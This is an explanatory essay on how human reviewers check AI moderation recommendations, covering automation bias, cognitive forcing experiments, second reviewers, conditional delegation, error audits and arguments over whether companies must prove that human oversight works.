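The reviewers catch 30 of the software's 100 errors and add 10 new ones, so 80 mistakes remain. Their approval rate is 96%, but any team that overrides 40 recommendations would have the same rate, and the number of remaining mistakes could be anywhere from 60, if every override were right, to 140, if every override were wrong. A manager who checked only the overrides would learn that 75% were right but would not see the 70 posts that reviewers should have saved.

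Real approval rates can be just as hard to interpret. Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest automation bias, but "high risk" could still be a reasonable label if other prisoners reoffend much less often.

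A better approval step would catch more than 30 of the 100 errors without adding many more than 10.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers can catch more errors if they judge each case before they see the recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes it hard to accept an answer without thinking. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

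*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

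| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away were about as accurate as if they had guessed. The forcing features recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three features did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

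Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject more good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. Forcing would therefore improve accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the suggestions were wrong. If 5% were wrong, it would lower accuracy from 69% to 65%. This calculation is rough, and the five-point gap behind it could be due to chance. But a platform with accurate software should probably reserve forcing for actions where following bad advice is much worse than rejecting good advice, such as permanently deleting an account.

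Agudo and colleagues isolated the effect of deciding before seeing an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. The AI system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after.

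Much of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own judgment. Only 43% of them were then right, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, but 32 settled on "medium", the option in between, so the AI had made more people unsure than it had persuaded.

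A second experiment with 260 people and clearer cases confirmed the effect on the first judgement. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly pointed to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment rated the defendant's guilt at 18 on a scale of 0 to 100, while those who had already seen it gave a rating of 28.

A platform should therefore record the first judgement and act on it, instead of just asking the reviewer whether she wants to change her mind. If she would keep a post and the AI recommends removing it, the case can go to a second reviewer who sees neither opinion. But reviewers need to see the recommendation at some point, because it often helps. When the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its assessments judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't seen them yet.

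A first judgement can also make a reviewer stubborn. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted an AI system's advice more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their own judgement. A reviewer who has misread a threat as a joke may therefore dismiss a correct warning from the software, or feel surer of the mistake if the software makes it too.

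Forcing doesn't always reduce bias either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. Those decisions are similar to the ones made in a suicide queue.

People also find forcing designs unpleasant, and participants in the meal experiment rated them as more complex. The more participants liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when the system was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a design. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that people who already tended to reason things through benefited most. It also quotes a researcher who thinks professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate the extra effort better than consumers.

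A gentler method is to show only part of the software's explanation, so the reviewer has to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. They report that partial explanations reduced overreliance. People can check their own answers in both tasks, which is less often possible when judging a threat.

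### Hiding the score and asking for reasons

A platform can also show the recommendation but hide the score. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 may decide that checking is pointless, although a low score could prompt her to look more closely. The evidence that showing low scores helps is weak. One group in the meal experiment saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Hiding the score may also do little harm in a review queue, since it hardly affected accuracy on the uncertain cases in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

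Reviewers can often guess a case's score even when it is hidden. If the queue runs from the highest score to the lowest, the first case of the day is the one the software scored as most suspicious. A platform could make the score harder to guess by mixing in some low-scoring cases, which would also let it audit posts that nobody would otherwise read.

Hiding the recommendation altogether may change which mistakes people make, even if it doesn't change how many. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared recommendations with a design that helps people weigh hypotheses for themselves, much like the arguments for and against that Sekwenz and colleagues tested. The 290 participants performed equally well with both designs, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to make up their minds, and their errors shifted. A platform that compared only accuracy would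 miss this shift, which matters a great deal if wrongful account closures replace missed insults.

Requiring a written reason should make a reviewer notice when she doesn't have one. But if only overrides need a reason, approving becomes the quicker choice. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to type in the correct figure. If a reason takes a minute to write, requiring one for the 40 overrides would take the team 40 minutes, but it would discourage overrides, which the approval step exists to produce. Requiring one for all 960 approvals would take 16 hours. It makes more sense to require a reason for whichever decision is harder to undo, whether or not the software recommended it.

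It is not clear that writing makes people think harder. The *AI Watchdog* experiment gave 150 people a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices, for example by steering them to a worse and more expensive hotel. People who saw no warning followed its recommendations 72% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw a warning they could dismiss. Those who had to write a reply to the same warning followed the chatbot 63% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from either of the other results. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

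Reasons are more clearly useful to the next person who handles the case. If a reviewer has to mark the message her decision rests on, whoever hears the appeal can check it in seconds.

### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers, each as good as those in the example, independently judge all 1,000 removals, and either can stop a removal. Together they would catch 51 of the 100 errors and wrongly stop about 20 correct removals, leaving 69 mistakes instead of the 80 with one reviewer. At 30 seconds per case, the second review adds more than eight hours of work, or about 45 minutes for each mistake it prevents. That time would be well spent on account closures but not on rude replies.

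The calculation depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both find the same cases hard, the second reviewer might catch only 5 of the 70 errors that the first missed. She would also add about 10 mistakes, so 85 would remain, more than with one reviewer.

Showing both reviewers the same recommendation makes shared mistakes more likely. Beck and colleagues warn that when people have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement can overstate the quality of their work. They also cite research in which people's mistakes were more systematic with machine suggestions than without them. The second reviewer should therefore not see the recommendation, including in the AI Act's two-person check on face recognition matches.

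A second reviewer needs to see at least some cases where the first reviewer agreed with the software, especially when the action can't be undone. Sending only the overrides to a second reviewer could save money and would correct some of the 10 wrongful ones, but it would catch none of the 70 missed errors, which are all among the approvals.

### Time, context and the authority to stop

At 180 cases an hour, the reviewer in the earlier example had no time to question any recommendation, but extra time alone may not help much. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), and people who took longer over the whole task were not noticeably more accurate. After the researchers accounted for other differences between participants, the slower ones caught more mistakes but also changed more figures that were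 already right.

Review time is most useful when the reviewer can use it to find a fact that decides the case. Google's reviewers could have looked at the San Francisco father's photographs for an hour without learning that a nurse had asked for them. A platform can measure how much context helps by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to see only the flagged message and half to see the whole conversation, then comparing each group's decisions with a specialist panel's. Because reading the whole conversation intrudes further on the user's privacy, the platform should know whether it improves decisions before making it routine.

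An enforced pause is hard to combine with a quota. A reviewer who must handle 120 cases an hour has 30 seconds for each, and the 30-second wait in the meal experiment would use all of that time. If a platform adds a pause without lowering the quota, reviewers will probably approve cases more quickly once the pause ends.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop an action. Companies can easily undermine that authority if supervisors question every override but no approvals, or if reviewers have a target for agreeing with the software. A simple rule would let any reviewer stop an irreversible action and let only a second, independent person restart it. In the example, specialists would have 40 stopped removals to check, which would take just under seven hours at ten minutes each. If they made no mistakes, they would correct all 10 wrongful overrides.

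Reviewers should sometimes be able to stop a whole category of automatic actions. Suppose the software starts treating the lyrics of a new song as death threats. A reviewer who can only override one case at a time will correct the same mistake all day, while her colleagues approve some of the other mistaken actions. If she can pause automatic action on posts with those lyrics, she only has to fix the problem once. She might also pause a rule that works, so the pause should end after a few hours unless a supervisor confirms it.

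### Setting limits in advance

People can decide in advance where the software may act alone, instead of checking its decisions one by one. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, propose this for the huge number of moderation decisions that matter little individually. A moderator searches for a word, looks at what the model predicts for comments that contain it, and decides whether to trust the model on such comments. If she does, the software acts on those that the model predicts are toxic.

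This differs from a threshold, which accepts the model's decision wherever the model is confident. It also differs from a keyword filter, which acts on every comment containing a listed word, including a swear word in a friendly joke. Even "you" can be a good rule for a model that can tell a personal attack from an ordinary reference, though a keyword filter for "you" would be absurd.

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers, most of whom knew little about moderation, and had each write at least ten rules. Some wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the researchers had trained the model on, and others for Reddit comments, which the model handled much worse. Even when the model flagged only Reddit comments that it scored very high, about four in ten of them were harmless.

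| | Compared with the model alone | Compared with plain keyword filters |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Higher precision | Higher precision |
| Reddit comments | Higher precision | No improvement |

The rules limited the damage from an unsuitable model but could not make it work well. Showing people the words the model relied on most helped them write rules faster. But on Reddit it also made their rules less precise overall, probably because it led them to choose common swear words that often appear in harmless comments there.

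The method has a serious limitation in that it may miss sensitive cases. The experiment mainly measured precision, on the assumption that moderators ignore comments outside the rules, but a message from someone who plans to kill herself may contain none of the listed words. In such queues, advance rules are more useful as prohibitions. A platform could bar software from acting alone on memorial pages, children's accounts or anything that leads to a police report.

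Advance rules can also give reviewers more time for difficult cases. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 recommended removals are copies of known spam and contain only 6 of the 100 errors. If the software removes those 600 without review, reviewers have two and a half times as long for each of the other 400. If the extra time raises their catch rate from 30% to 50%, they find 47 errors instead of 30. The platform would have to check the rule again whenever it changed the model, because the rule was based on how the old model behaved.

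### Finding the mistakes that reviewers miss

To learn how many errors its reviewers miss, a platform needs an independent second opinion. The most direct method is to have specialists judge a random sample of cases without seeing the earlier decisions. If they judged 100 of the 960 approved removals, they would find about 7 mistakes, and the platform could conclude only that between about 30 and 130 of the 960 were wrong. This is still far more than it could learn from the approval rate. The platform should also have specialists check the 40 overrides and a sample of the posts that the software never flagged.

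Measuring rare mistakes requires much larger samples. If specialists judge 300 approvals and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 1%. Specialists also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of the 960 approved removals, they will appear to find about 111 wrongful removals instead of the actual 70. Having several specialists judge each sampled case reduces this problem. It also identifies disputed cases, which are better evidence about the policy than about the reviewer.

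Inserted cases are an easier way to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The platform puts cases with known answers into the queue and attaches wrong recommendations to some of them. If reviewers see 100 such recommendations and reject 30, they catch about 30% of errors of that kind. A single reviewer's result is much less certain. If she rejects 6 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 50%, so a manager shouldn't discipline her for that result.

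The platform inserts cases whose answers specialists agreed on, and these cases are usually clear, so reviewers will catch more of the inserted errors than of the real ones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases, for instance if the accounts have no history. If the software makes 5 mistakes per 1,000 cases and the platform inserts 50 more, reviewers meet mistakes about ten times as often. This may keep them alert, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the insertions continue. In an emergency queue, an inserted suicide message must never trigger a real call to the police, and reviewing it takes time that a real case may need. If the platform inserts tests only in quiet hours, it won't find out how reviewers perform under pressure.

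Appeals take the platform the least work because users pick out the suspected mistakes themselves, but they give the least reliable estimate of how many mistakes there are. Suppose appeals come from half of the 70 people whose posts reviewers wrongly removed and from 5% of the 890 whose removals were justified. If the platform decides all of these roughly 80 appeals correctly, it reverses 44% of them. If people lose trust in the process and only 10% of the 70 appeal, the reversal rate drops to 14%, although the reviewers made the same mistakes. A falling reversal rate is therefore good news only if blind reviews show the same trend.

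Platforms also learn almost nothing from reversals about the 10 posts that reviewers wrongly left up, unless the people who reported them use their right to complain under the Digital Services Act. Article 21 of the Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The body can't impose a binding decision, but its staff don't work for the platform and have less reason to defer to the platform's software. Users who do this are an even smaller and more determined group than those who appeal, so a high reversal rate among them can't simply be applied to all removals. The reason a body ruled against the platform also matters. If the platform never sent the disputed post, the ruling doesn't show whether the reviewer judged it correctly.

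### Must a company prove that review works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they wrongly rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research shows people do badly. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed or controversial system, because a person supposedly has the last word, and let the responsible agencies and vendors shift the blame when it fails.

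In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. The reviewer in the example is in a similar position, because the platform's records show that she approved a wrongful removal but may not show that she had 20 seconds to decide.

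Green proposes that before institutions adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show that people can oversee it as promised. This is practical for ordinary removals, because a platform could gather the figures in the example within weeks. It would then have to decide whether reducing 100 mistakes to 80 is good enough. At 30 seconds a case, reducing the total by one mistake takes 25 minutes of review, which is reasonable for account closures but hard to justify for rude replies.

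It is much harder to prove that reviewers catch errors in rare and serious cases. A platform needs roughly 100 real errors to estimate the share that reviewers catch, give or take about ten percentage points. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, specialists would have to review 20,000 cases to find that many errors. For attack threats, that could take longer than the software stays in use. Inserting test cases into the queue would be quicker, but would probably make the reviewers look better than they are.

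The proposal could also backfire. If a company has to prove that human review works and can't, its cheapest option is to drop the review and keep the software. Software should therefore be barred from contributing to irreversible decisions until human review of its recommendations has been shown to work. A platform could still gather evidence in a silent trial, in which the software records its recommendations without showing them to reviewers, who decide as they did before. This would show how well the software and the reviewers each do alone. The platform would need a second, limited trial to measure what happens when reviewers see the recommendations.

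Defenders of human review can reply that imperfect review is better than none. In the example, 30 people keep posts that the software would have removed. A reviewer can also notice a new kind of mistake, listen to an explanation and give one. This is a good reason to keep reviewers if the platform will use the software anyway, but not to adopt software that would be unacceptable without them. Green mainly criticizes using human review to justify adopting such software.

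But the reply works only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they add. If only 10 of the 40 overrides had been right, 120 mistakes would remain, and the platform would have done better without review. Defenders therefore need much the same measurements Green asks for.

These measurements also affect who is accountable. A reviewer can explain why she approved a removal, but the company chose the software, the quota and the information on her screen. If the company knows that its reviewers catch 30% of errors, it knows that about 70 of every 100 will get through, whoever is on shift, and it can't credibly treat each of them as one employee's failure.
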